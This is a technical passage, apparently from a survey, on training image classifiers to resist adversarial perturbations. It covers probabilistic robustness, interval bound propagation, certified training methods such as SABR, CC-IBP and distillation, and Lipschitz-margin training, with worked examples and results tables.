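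The weight $\lambda$ determines how small a high-loss region can be before it has little effect on training. If the attacker could choose any density, the inner maximum would be $\lambda\log\int_{\mathcal S}e^{L/\lambda}\,d\delta$, a soft version of the maximum loss. If the loss is 5 on 1% of the perturbation set and 0 elsewhere, this soft maximum is 4.5 for $\lambda=0.1$ but only 0.9 for $\lambda=1$, measured relative to a loss of 0 everywhere. A region with the same loss that fills only $10^{-33}$ of the set contributes almost nothing even at $\lambda=0.1$. Dong and colleagues use simpler families of distributions, but these involve the same trade-off between high loss and spread.

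Perturbations from the learned distribution were more varied than those from PGD with random restarts. Against an ordinarily trained network, they were on average 1.95 apart in $\ell_2$ distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD. Dong and colleagues report that this variety led to a flatter loss surface and better robustness than leading adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The learned distributions produced attacks about as strong as PGD's, so any benefit probably comes more from smoothing the loss than from finding errors that PGD misses.

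### Regional adversarial training

In *Regional Adversarial Training for Better Robust Generalization*, Song, Fan and colleagues (2021) get varied perturbations from a single PGD run. Let $x'_f$ be the first misclassified point on the attack path and $x'_e$ the path's last point. The method then samples training points as follows.

1. Pick a random point $\bar x$ on the line between $x'_f$ and $x'_e$.
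2. Pick a scale $s$ between 0 and $S$, where $S$ is 2 or 3, and set $\hat x=x+s(\bar x-x)$.
3. Give the correct class the target probability $\beta=\beta_{\max}-s(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})/S$, and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Repeat this for $m$ points per image and lower their average cross-entropy.

If a pixel has changed by 4/255 at the first error and by 8/255 at the end, the change halfway between is 6/255. A scale of 1.5 increases it to 9/255. With $S=2$, $\beta_{\max}=1$ and $\beta_{\min}=0.7$, the correct class gets a target of 0.775. The sampled point can thus lie outside the usual radius, where the softer target trains the classifier to be less confident.

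Song and colleagues support the sliding target with a plot in which the loss for one CIFAR-10 image rises with distance along one direction. This describes how a network behaves now, but the better reason to soften a target is that a person would be less sure of the label, and the plot doesn't show that.

They report consistent improvements over standard adversarial training on three datasets, smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, and steadier results when the PGD settings change. The method needs no extra attack steps, though each of the $m$ points requires a training gradient. In each round, all the points for an image lie in one plane through it, in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the gain is more likely to come from regularisation than from coverage. An ablation with the same soft targets on ordinary PGD points would separate the effect of the targets from that of the choice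 of points.

### Probabilistically robust learning

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax the requirement itself. They note that the perturbations which cause errors often fill a very small volume, and argue that training against all of them is too conservative. Their classifier has to be right on all but a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations, drawn at random from a distribution $\mathfrak r$ such as the uniform one:

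$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf 1\big\{\mathbb P_{\delta\sim\mathfrak r}[\text{error at }x+\delta]>\rho\big\}\Big]$$

For a general loss, a quantile takes the place of the maximum. It is the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of perturbations:

$$u_\rho(x,y)=\inf\big\{u:\ \mathbb P_{\delta\sim\mathfrak r}[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)>u]\le\rho\big\}$$

Quantiles are hard to minimise by gradient steps. Robey and colleagues therefore use the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance that averages the loss over the worst share $\rho$ of cases. It is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile:

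$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\inf_\alpha\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\mathfrak r}\big[\max(0,\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\alpha)\big]\Big\}$$

Suppose that out of 100 random perturbations, 95 have a loss of 0.1 and the others have losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average is 0.245 and the maximum is 5. For $\rho=0.05$ the quantile is 0.1, and the five larger losses don't affect it, however large they are. CVaR is the average of those five losses, 3, so minimising it penalises them.

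Training alternates between the threshold $\alpha$ and the network.

1. Draw $M$ random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
2. Raise $\alpha$ if more than a share $\rho$ of the losses reach it, and lower it otherwise. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a fixed number of times.
3. Update the network to reduce the losses that exceed $\alpha$.

The method computes no gradients with respect to the pixels, so it takes much less compute than PGD training. But with $\rho=0.01$, it takes 100 draws for an average of one to fall in the worst 1%.

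### What the relaxation saves in theory

Robey and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem can need fewer training examples. For any $\rho_0$ between 0 and ½, they construct a family of classifiers for which full robustness needs on the order of $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ examples. With a tolerance between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$, the relaxed problem needs only a constant number, as ordinary learning does.

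The gap grows without limit as $\rho_0$ shrinks, but slowly. The logarithm is about 7 for a tolerance of 1% and 20 for one in a million. The family of problems also depends on $\rho_0$, so the result shows that such problems exist but doesn't predict savings for image networks.

A second result concerns clean accuracy. For two Gaussian classes and an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, the best linear classifier under the relaxed requirement is also the best against an attacker with a smaller radius $v_\rho$. This radius is the distance from the centre of the ball to a flat cut that removes a fraction $\rho$ of its volume.

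In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat cut through its centre. With 3,072 dimensions and $\rho=0.01$, $v_\rho$ is only about 4% of $\epsilon$, so at the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, the classifier is trained to resist an attacker with a radius of about 0.02. Robey and colleagues show that, for any positive $\rho$, the gap to the best clean error disappears as the dimension grows, but the classifier also loses its protection against an attacker.

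### Right on 99% of perturbations, wrong under attack

The linear score from the first section shows how weak the relaxed requirement is for an image with 3,072 values. Suppose all the weights have equal size and the attacker's $\ell_\infty$ radius is 8/255. Random perturbations drawn uniformly within this radius shift the score by varying amounts, and the attacker can shift it by 96 times the standard deviation of those shifts. The table gives the share of random perturbations that cause an error, for images at different distances from the boundary.

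| Nearest error | Errors among random perturbations within 8/255 |
|---|---|
| 0.1/255 | 12% |
| 0.2/255 | 0.8% |
| 0.5/255 | About 1 in a billion |
| 1/255 | About 1 in $10^{33}$ |

An image only 0.2/255 from an error, one fortieth of the attacker's allowed radius, still passes the 99% requirement. In a random draw, harmful and helpful pixel changes nearly cancel, so the score rarely shifts far enough to cause an error. A search finds the error in one gradient step, because the gradient gives the right direction for every pixel.

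Experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are consistent with this calculation. Robey and colleagues counted the test images that each network classified correctly on at least 99% of random perturbations, and also ran PGD attacks. DALE searches for perturbations with Langevin steps, which are gradient steps with added noise, while TERM uses a soft maximum of the loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey's thesis (2024), also describes DALE.

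| Training | Clean | Right on 99% of random perturbations | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| TERM | 93.19% | 76.46% | 8.93% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Probabilistically robust training scores highest on the 99% test, its own measure, but does no better than ordinary training under attack. Robey and colleagues report a lead of more than six points over all baselines, but the lead over DALE is 5.65. The lead comes from clean accuracy. The probabilistically robust network starts 9 points above the PGD-trained network on clean images and loses 5 points on the 99% test, while the PGD-trained network loses only 2.

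Results on SVHN and MNIST follow a similar pattern. On SVHN, the method scored 91.74% on the 99% test and 3.11% under PGD. On MNIST, it beat PGD training by 0.2 points on the 99% test, but under PGD it scored 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for PGD training. A smaller $\rho$ improved accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues had seen the same failure with a stability penalty. They implemented an earlier method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on a clean image and on a copy with random Gaussian noise. TRADES uses an adversarial example instead of the noisy copy. The network trained with noise had 94.64% accuracy on clean images and 0.15% accuracy under a PGD attack.

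Probabilistic robustness makes sense when nobody chooses the perturbation, as with sensor noise, and there it avoids the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. Lowering the tolerance $\rho$ cannot make it a substitute for worst-case robustness. In the linear example, ruling out errors within even 1/255 would require a $\rho$ near $10^{-33}$, which is too small to measure with any feasible number of random draws. Randomized smoothing, covered later, also uses random noise, but it turns the classifier into a vote over noisy copies of the input and can therefore guarantee robustness within a radius.

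## Bound the loss over the whole region

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point its attack finds, but worse points may exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1. A small network still classified the image correctly after 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within that radius that made the network classify it as a two.

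Certified training approaches the worst loss from above. It computes a number $\overline L$ that is at least as large as the loss anywhere in the perturbation set, and trains the network to reduce it:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{attack}},y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ \overline L(\theta,x,y)$$

As with the exact maximum, a value of $\overline L$ below $\log 2$ proves the image safe, whatever attack anyone tries.

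### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which encloses every value inside the network in an interval. For an $\ell_\infty$ radius $\epsilon$, each input value starts in the interval from $x_i-\epsilon$ to $x_i+\epsilon$. Let $\mu$ hold the centres of a layer's input intervals and $r$ their half-widths. An affine layer, which multiplies by a weight matrix $W$ and adds $b$, turns them into

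$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Input $j$ can move by at most $r_j$ from its centre, which moves output $i$ by at most $|W_{ij}|\,r_j$. In the worst case all these movements push the output in the same direction, so they add up.

A ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Its output never falls when its input rises, so an interval $[\underline z,\overline z]$ becomes $[\max(0,\underline z),\ \max(0,\overline z)]$. Repeating these two steps through the network gives a lower and an upper bound for every logit. Gowal and colleagues then build a list of worst-case logits:

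$$\hat z_k=\begin{cases}\underline z_k, & k=y\\ \overline z_k, & k\neq y\end{cases}$$

Cross-entropy rises when the correct logit falls or a wrong one rises, so the cross-entropy of $\hat z$ is an upper bound on the worst loss. The training loss combines it with the ordinary loss on the clean image, whose logits are $z$:

$$\kappa\,\mathrm{CE}(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat z,y)$$

Bounding each logit separately loses some precision. Suppose a hidden unit has a value between 1.1 and 1.9 and adds that value to each of two logits. It has no effect on their difference, but bounding the logits separately would reduce the lower bound on that difference by 0.8. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last affine layer with the subtraction of the logits and bounding the differences, which gave a small but consistent improvement.

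The bounds take about as much compute as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD training.

### A safe input that IBP cannot certify

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score, which is positive when the prediction is correct:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad s=h_1-h_2-0.5$$

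At $x=(1,\,0.5)$ the hidden units are 1.5 and 0.5, and the score is 0.5. With a radius of 0.2, $x_1$ can range from 0.8 to 1.2 and $x_2$ from 0.3 to 0.7. Both hidden units stay positive, so the score equals $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)-0.5=2x_2-0.5$. Its lowest value is $2\times0.3-0.5=0.1$, so the input is safe.

IBP proceeds as follows.

1. The first hidden unit has centre 1.5 and half-width $0.2+0.2=0.4$, so it lies between 1.1 and 1.9.
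2. The second has centre 0.5 and the same half-width, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.9.
3. The lowest score consistent with these intervals is $1.1-0.9-0.5=-0.3$.

The bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify the input. The first unit reaches 1.1 only when $x_1=0.8$, and the second reaches 0.9 only when $x_1=1.2$. IBP replaces the inputs with separate intervals for the hidden units, and these intervals don't capture that both units depend on the same $x_1$.

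At radius 0.1, the intervals are 1.3 to 1.7 and 0.3 to 0.7, and the bound is $1.3-0.7-0.5=0.1$, which certifies the input. At radius $\epsilon$, the IBP bound in this example is $0.5-4\epsilon$, while the true minimum is $0.5-2\epsilon$ for $\epsilon$ up to 0.25. IBP therefore certifies radii below 0.125, half the distance to the nearest error.

### What a loose bound does to training

At radius 0.2, the true worst cross-entropy in the example is 0.64, but the IBP loss is 0.85. Training on the IBP loss therefore keeps changing the weights as if the input were unsafe. It can lower this loss by raising the score, or by shrinking the intervals through removing weights whose effects cancel in the score but add up in the bound.

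A network with the single hidden unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$ and the score $h-0.5$ gives the same outputs near $(1,\,0.5)$, and its IBP bound at radius 0.2 is exactly 0.1. However, it computes a simpler function that ignores $x_1$, so at $(0.2,\,0.6)$ its score is 0.7, while the original network's is 0.3. If the data require both inputs, the replacement has a tighter bound but lower accuracy. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, blame this over-regularisation for the low clean accuracy of IBP-trained networks.

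IBP training does make the bounds tighter. Gowal and colleagues compared the IBP bounds on their trained networks with an exact solver, with a limit of 10 minutes per image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 31.56% of test images and the solver certified 32.04%. At 2/255 the gap was wider, at 44.12% and 50.02%.

Loose bounds get much looser with depth. Müller and colleagues measured how much intervals widen in each layer and found factors between 10 and 100 for most linear and convolutional layers. They also proved that the average output width of a ReLU layer grows faster than its input width when more input intervals have negative centres than positive ones, a pattern they observed in trained networks. For example, if a unit's input interval is centred at −0.15, its output is 0 for a half-width of 0.1, between 0 and 0.05 for a half-width of 0.2, and between 0 and 0.25 for a half-width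 of 0.4. Doubling the half-width from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore makes the output interval five times as wide.

### Increasing the radius during training

With such growth, an untrained deep network would have huge IBP losses at the full radius. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with $\epsilon=0$, where the bounds equal the network's outputs, and raise the radius slowly to its target. Over the same period they lower $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.5, so training begins with the clean loss alone. They found in an ablation that the radius schedule was necessary. It resembles the gradual increase that made PGD training work at large radii, but IBP needs it even at ordinary radii.

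The first training schedules took hundreds of epochs. Shi and colleagues shortened them in 2021 with batch normalisation, a penalty during the warm-up, and initial weights that make the intervals grow at a constant rate across layers. A recent CIFAR-10 schedule for a radius of 8/255 trains for one epoch at radius zero, then increases the radius over the next 120 of its 240 epochs.

The final training radius can also be larger than the required radius. On MNIST, Gowal and colleagues got their best certified accuracy at radius 0.1 from a network trained at radius 0.2.

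### Tighter relaxations

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each hidden unit depends on the input. If a ReLU's input is positive throughout the set, its output equals its input. If the input can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the ReLU is called unstable, and its output $h$ for an input $z$ satisfies

$$\max(0,z)\ \le\ h\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

The right-hand side is the straight line joining the outputs at the two ends of the interval. In the example, both units stay positive at radius 0.2, so a linear relaxation recovers the expression $2x_2-0.5$ and gives the exact minimum. At radius 0.3, the second unit's input ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so the upper line makes the bound slightly loose.

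| Radius | True lowest score | Linear relaxation | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.7 |

Complete verifiers, which can always reach an answer given enough time, remove this remaining error by branch and bound. They split an unstable ReLU into two cases, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and bound each separately. At radius 0.3, the second case gives a score of at least 0.4, but the first gives a lowest score of −0.1, reached at $(1,\,0.2)$, so the verifier has found a real classification error. A network with many unstable ReLUs can need exponentially many cases, so verifiers stop after a time limit and count undecided images as uncertified.

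In practice, training on a tighter bound can lead to worse certified robustness. Training with hBox, a relaxation strictly tighter than IBP, certified less than training with IBP. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) proves that this could not happen with a perfect optimiser, because a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every input that the looser one does on any given network.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* attributes this to two other properties of relaxations, continuity and sensitivity. Some linear relaxations, for example, bound an unstable ReLU from below by either $h\ge0$ or $h\ge z$, whichever fits the interval better. A tiny change in the weights can switch the line and make the bound jump, which the gradient does not reflect. IBP bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

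Training with looser bounds does not always give better results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Gowal and colleagues obtained a lower certified accuracy with IBP than with the tighter method of Wong and colleagues. However, the tighter method took 2 minutes per epoch on the small MNIST network, compared with 3.5 seconds for IBP. As a compromise, CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method, computes the hidden intervals with IBP and the final bounds with a linear relaxation. Training can then shift gradually from these bounds to pure IBP as the radius grows. Since then, most leading methods have used IBP during training and reserved tight relaxations for verification.

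### SABR propagates a smaller box

Because intervals grow so quickly, a smaller starting box gives much tighter bounds. Müller and colleagues' method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), propagates a small box around the point where an attack found the highest loss. Each training step on an image $x$ goes as follows.

1. Run PGD within the full radius $\epsilon$ and keep the point with the highest loss.
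2. Choose the box radius $\tau=\lambda\epsilon$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
3. Move the point to the nearest position $x'$ within $\epsilon-\tau$ of $x$, so that the whole box around $x'$ lies in the perturbation set.
4. Propagate this box with IBP, compute the cross-entropy of its worst-case logits, and update the network to reduce it.

In the example with $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the attack ends at $(1,\,0.3)$. The box has radius 0.1, so its centre moves to $(1,\,0.4)$. The first hidden unit then lies between 1.2 and 1.6 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, which gives a bound of $1.2-0.8-0.5=-0.1$. For any $\lambda$, the bound is $0.1-0.4\lambda$, which equals the attack's score of 0.1 at $\lambda=0$ and the full IBP bound of −0.3 at $\lambda=1$. $\lambda$ therefore controls how strongly training penalises wide intervals.

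The SABR loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst loss, because it leaves out points outside the small box. If PGD misses an error, the small box can miss it too. GAIRAT and MMA had a similar weakness, but here a verifier covers the whole perturbation set after training, so an error that training missed leaves the image uncertified and doesn't inflate the result.

### Mixing the attack loss with the IBP loss

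De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, get the same control without choosing a box. Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss at the attacked image and $L_{\text{IBP}}$ the IBP loss over the full set. Their MTL-IBP loss is a weighted average:

$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

A second version, CC-IBP, mixes the differences between the correct logit and the others before computing the cross-entropy. If $d_{\text{adv}}$ contains these differences at the attacked image and $\underline d$ their IBP lower bounds, the mixture is

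$$(1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,\underline d$$

A third version, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the two losses. In the example, CC-IBP gives a mixed score of $0.1-0.4\alpha$, the same formula as SABR with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the CC-IBP loss is 0.744 and the MTL-IBP loss is 0.749. The MTL-IBP loss is never smaller than the CC-IBP loss because cross-entropy is convex.

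De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single coefficient $\alpha$ raises the loss continuously from the attack loss at $\alpha=0$ to the IBP loss at $\alpha=1$. SABR also fits this definition. Networks trained with $\alpha$ near 0 are hard to certify even with a complete verifier. When $\alpha$ is near 1, IBP alone can certify most of the certifiable images, but clean accuracy is low. The best value depends on the verifier, since a weak verifier needs a network with tighter intervals.

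Useful weights on the IBP loss vary widely. A 2026 method with a similar mixture used 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 0.005 on TinyImageNet at 1/255. A weight below 1% can still matter because a deep network's IBP loss may be far larger than its attack loss.

The SABR paper presented the method as a more accurate estimate of the worst loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this explanation and found that a more accurate estimate did not necessarily improve the results for SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP. The coefficient seems to work mainly by controlling how much training simplifies the network to make it easier to verify.

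Most of their experiments used a single FGSM step from a random start as the attack, though training on one-step attacks alone can collapse. The IBP term probably helps prevent this. If FGSM misses a misclassified point in the region, the attack loss stays low, but the IBP loss is still at least as large as the loss at that point.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks have higher clean accuracy and withstand attacks better than certified ones, but verifiers can prove little about them. Two 2026 methods use knowledge distillation, with an adversarially trained network as the teacher. The teacher's outputs guide a student network during training, and IBP makes the student easier to certify.

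De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a distillation term to CC-IBP and calls the result CC-Dist. The term compares the values entering the last layer, which are called features. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's feature $i$ on the clean image. The student's feature under attack and its IBP bounds are mixed with the coefficient $\alpha$ to give a lower value $\underline h_i$ and an upper value $\overline h_i$, and the penalty is

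$$\sum_i\max\big\{(\underline h_i-t_i)^2,\ (\overline h_i-t_i)^2\big\}$$

Suppose a student feature is 0.8 under attack and its IBP bounds are 0.2 and 1.8. With $\alpha=0.5$, the mixed values are 0.5 and 1.3. If the teacher's feature is 1.0, the squared distances are 0.25 and 0.09, and the penalty is the larger of the two, 0.25. Training therefore pulls the feature towards the teacher's value and narrows its interval.

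De Palma compared CC-Dist with CC-IBP over six runs per setting on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 (ImageNet shrunk to 64-by-64 images). Distillation raised average clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.6 points. It raised certified accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the difference of 0.16 points was well within the uncertainty.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, apply the teacher to the class probabilities. With $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_S$ for the student's, their AD-CERT loss is

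$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x+\delta)\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

where $\delta$ comes from a PGD attack on the student. The first term replaces the attack loss of MTL-IBP. Its gradient with respect to each student logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so it acts like adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as soft labels.

With ordinary labels, cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct logit grows, however large the logit margin is. The distillation term sets a finite target. If the teacher assigns probability 0.6 to the correct class and 0.2 to another, the student's target logit margin between them is $\log 3\approx1.1$. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the objective smoother. The target may also keep the weights smaller, and smaller weights give narrower intervals.

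De Palma calls the teacher's robustness essential, but Melis and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained teacher also helped. In single runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they certified 35.85% with a robust teacher, 35.37% with an ordinarily trained one and 34.80% with CC-IBP, which has no teacher. About half of AD-CERT's gain over CC-IBP remained without a robust teacher, which suggests that soft labels account for part of the gain.

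### Certified accuracy in 2026

Melis and colleagues compare AD-CERT with earlier methods on CNN-7, a network of seven convolutional and linear layers with ReLUs. All radii are in $\ell_\infty$, and each result lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
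| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

The first three rows come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that retuned the older methods. De Palma certified CC-Dist with the OVAL verifier, allowing at most 600 seconds per image. Melis and colleagues used $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier built on linear relaxations, and allowed at most 1,000 seconds.

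AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every column, but it leads CC-Dist by less than half a point, which is about the sampling error on 10,000 test images. Its clean accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. The two methods balance clean and certified accuracy differently, so the table doesn't show that either is better overall. Changing $\alpha$ might close either gap, which is why Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to ranking methods on single settings.

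Melis and colleagues also report a much larger lead over CC-Dist, 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using the same teacher, code and verifier for both methods. CC-Dist certified only 59.80% of images there, but averaged 64.43% in De Palma's six runs. The comparison used settings tuned for AD-CERT, so most of the 5.4 points probably comes from poor tuning of CC-Dist.

At radius 8/255, the choice of method hardly affects certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of CIFAR-10 test images in 2018, retuned IBP now certifies 35.28%, and AD-CERT adds about half a point. The newer methods mainly improve clean accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this radius, because SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change, certifies 40.39% with 54.84% clean accuracy.

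### The cost in clean accuracy

Comparing De Palma's student networks with their teachers shows what is lost in exchange for certification when the architecture stays the same. Verifying the teachers takes so long that the last column covers only the first 500 test images, so it isn't exactly comparable with the other two.

| Setting | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
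| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | CC-Dist student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | CC-Dist student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | CC-Dist student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| | CC-Dist student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

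On CIFAR-10, certified training lowers clean accuracy by 7 points at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255. The students also do worse than their teachers under AutoAttack. These results therefore give no evidence that certified training increases true robustness, but it does make the robustness provable. Over De Palma's six runs at 8/255, the student averaged 35.05% certified accuracy and 36.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about 1.4 points. For the teacher, the proofs rule out almost no values of true robust accuracy below 41.62%.

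The TinyImageNet teacher is an exception, with 17.4% of the 500 images certified. Melis and colleagues list the certified accuracy of their own teachers as about zero, but they tried only 10 images in each setting. If a network had a certified accuracy of 17.4%, a sample of 10 images would include no certified ones about 15% of the time.

Certified training is most attractive at small radii, where the loss of clean accuracy is moderate and the share of provably safe images is large. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a user who needs proofs must accept errors on nearly half of clean images. If measured resistance to strong attacks is enough, adversarial training is the better choice.

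### Computation and network size

Training takes less time than certification. Melis and colleagues estimate that a mixed loss with an $M$-step attack takes $M+2$ times as much computation as ordinary training, and that distillation adds one forward pass through the teacher. On part of one A100 graphics processor, AD-CERT took about 7 hours to train for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and certifying the test set took about three days. At 8/255, where the larger $\alpha$ gives tighter intervals, certification took 10 hours.

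To save time, they first discard misclassified images and those that AutoAttack can fool. To each remaining image, they apply IBP, two linear relaxations and branch and bound in turn, stopping as soon as one certifies the image.

The certified networks are small by current standards. Gowal and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network had 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters. For ImageNet64, they trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units, which they could certify only with IBP because a complete solver was too slow. The network had 15.96% clean accuracy and 6.13% certified accuracy at 1/255, while an ordinarily trained network had 51.16% clean accuracy.

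In 2026, De Palma's CC-Dist networks with CNN-7 averaged 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy on the same task. Certified accuracy has more than doubled, but the images are still small and the radius is a quarter of the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. De Palma and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that classified 57.70% of ImageNet images correctly under attack at that larger radius, but without a proof of robustness for any of them.

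## Guarantee a radius with Lipschitz limits or random noise

Interval bounds (IBP) track the perturbation set through the network separately for each image. This is unnecessary if a Lipschitz constant limits how fast the logit margin can change anywhere in the input space, because dividing the margin by that constant gives a safe radius. Randomized smoothing gets such a limit by adding random noise to the input many times and taking a vote over the resulting predictions. Lipschitz limits and smoothing both work most naturally in $\ell_2$, so radii in this section are in $\ell_2$ unless stated otherwise.

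### From a logit margin to a radius

A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if $|g(x)-g(x')|\le K\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$ for every pair of inputs. Let $g_j=f_y-f_j$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of class $j$, and suppose every such difference has constant at most $K$. Then

$$g_j(x+\delta)\ \ge\ g_j(x)-K\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

Class $j$ cannot overtake the correct class while $\lVert\delta\rVert_2<g_j(x)/K$. The smallest $g_j(x)$ is the logit margin, so the prediction cannot change within a radius of the margin divided by $K$. With a margin of 1.5 and $K=5$, the radius is 0.3. Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies both the margin and $K$ by 10, so the radius stays the same.

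Sometimes only a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the whole list of logits is available. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves that the margin then falls by at most $\sqrt2L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The factor $\sqrt2$ accounts for an attacker lowering the correct score and raising a wrong one at the same time. With $L=5$, the guaranteed radius shrinks from 0.3 to 0.21.

For the linear classifier with $w=(2,-1)$, the constant is $\sqrt5$ and the radius is $1.5/\sqrt5\approx0.67$, which is the exact distance to the boundary. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing the exact constant of a deep network is NP-hard. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any input, and a ReLU's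 constant is 1.

This product is exact for the small ReLU network that IBP could not certify at radius 0.2. Both its layers have constant $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. The score at $(1,\,0.5)$ is 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.25, and the nearest error is exactly that far away. The product can also be much larger than the true constant. If one layer multiplies two values by 10 and 0.1 and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, together they leave the values unchanged and have constant 1, but the product is 100.

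### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues train a network to have a large margin relative to its Lipschitz constant. For a desired radius $c$, each training round works as follows.

1. Compute the logits of each image.
2. Estimate the constant of each layer by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction that the layer stretches most. One step per round is enough, because the weights change slowly. Combine the layers' constants into $L$.
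3. Add $\sqrt2Lc$ to every wrong logit.
4. Compute the cross-entropy of the adjusted logits and update the network to reduce it.

Suppose $c=0.5$ and a two-class network has $L=2$ and a logit margin of 1.5 on some image. Step 3 reduces the margin to 0.09, which raises the cross-entropy from 0.20 to 0.65. Training can reduce the loss by increasing the margin or lowering $L$. The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to the batch.

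On a small network for handwritten digits, Lipschitz-margin training raised the median guaranteed radius from 0.012 to 1.02. Part of the gain came from a tighter bound on the network's slope. The computed Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the largest slope found by a search in the ordinary network, but only 1.4 times the largest slope found after Lipschitz-margin training.

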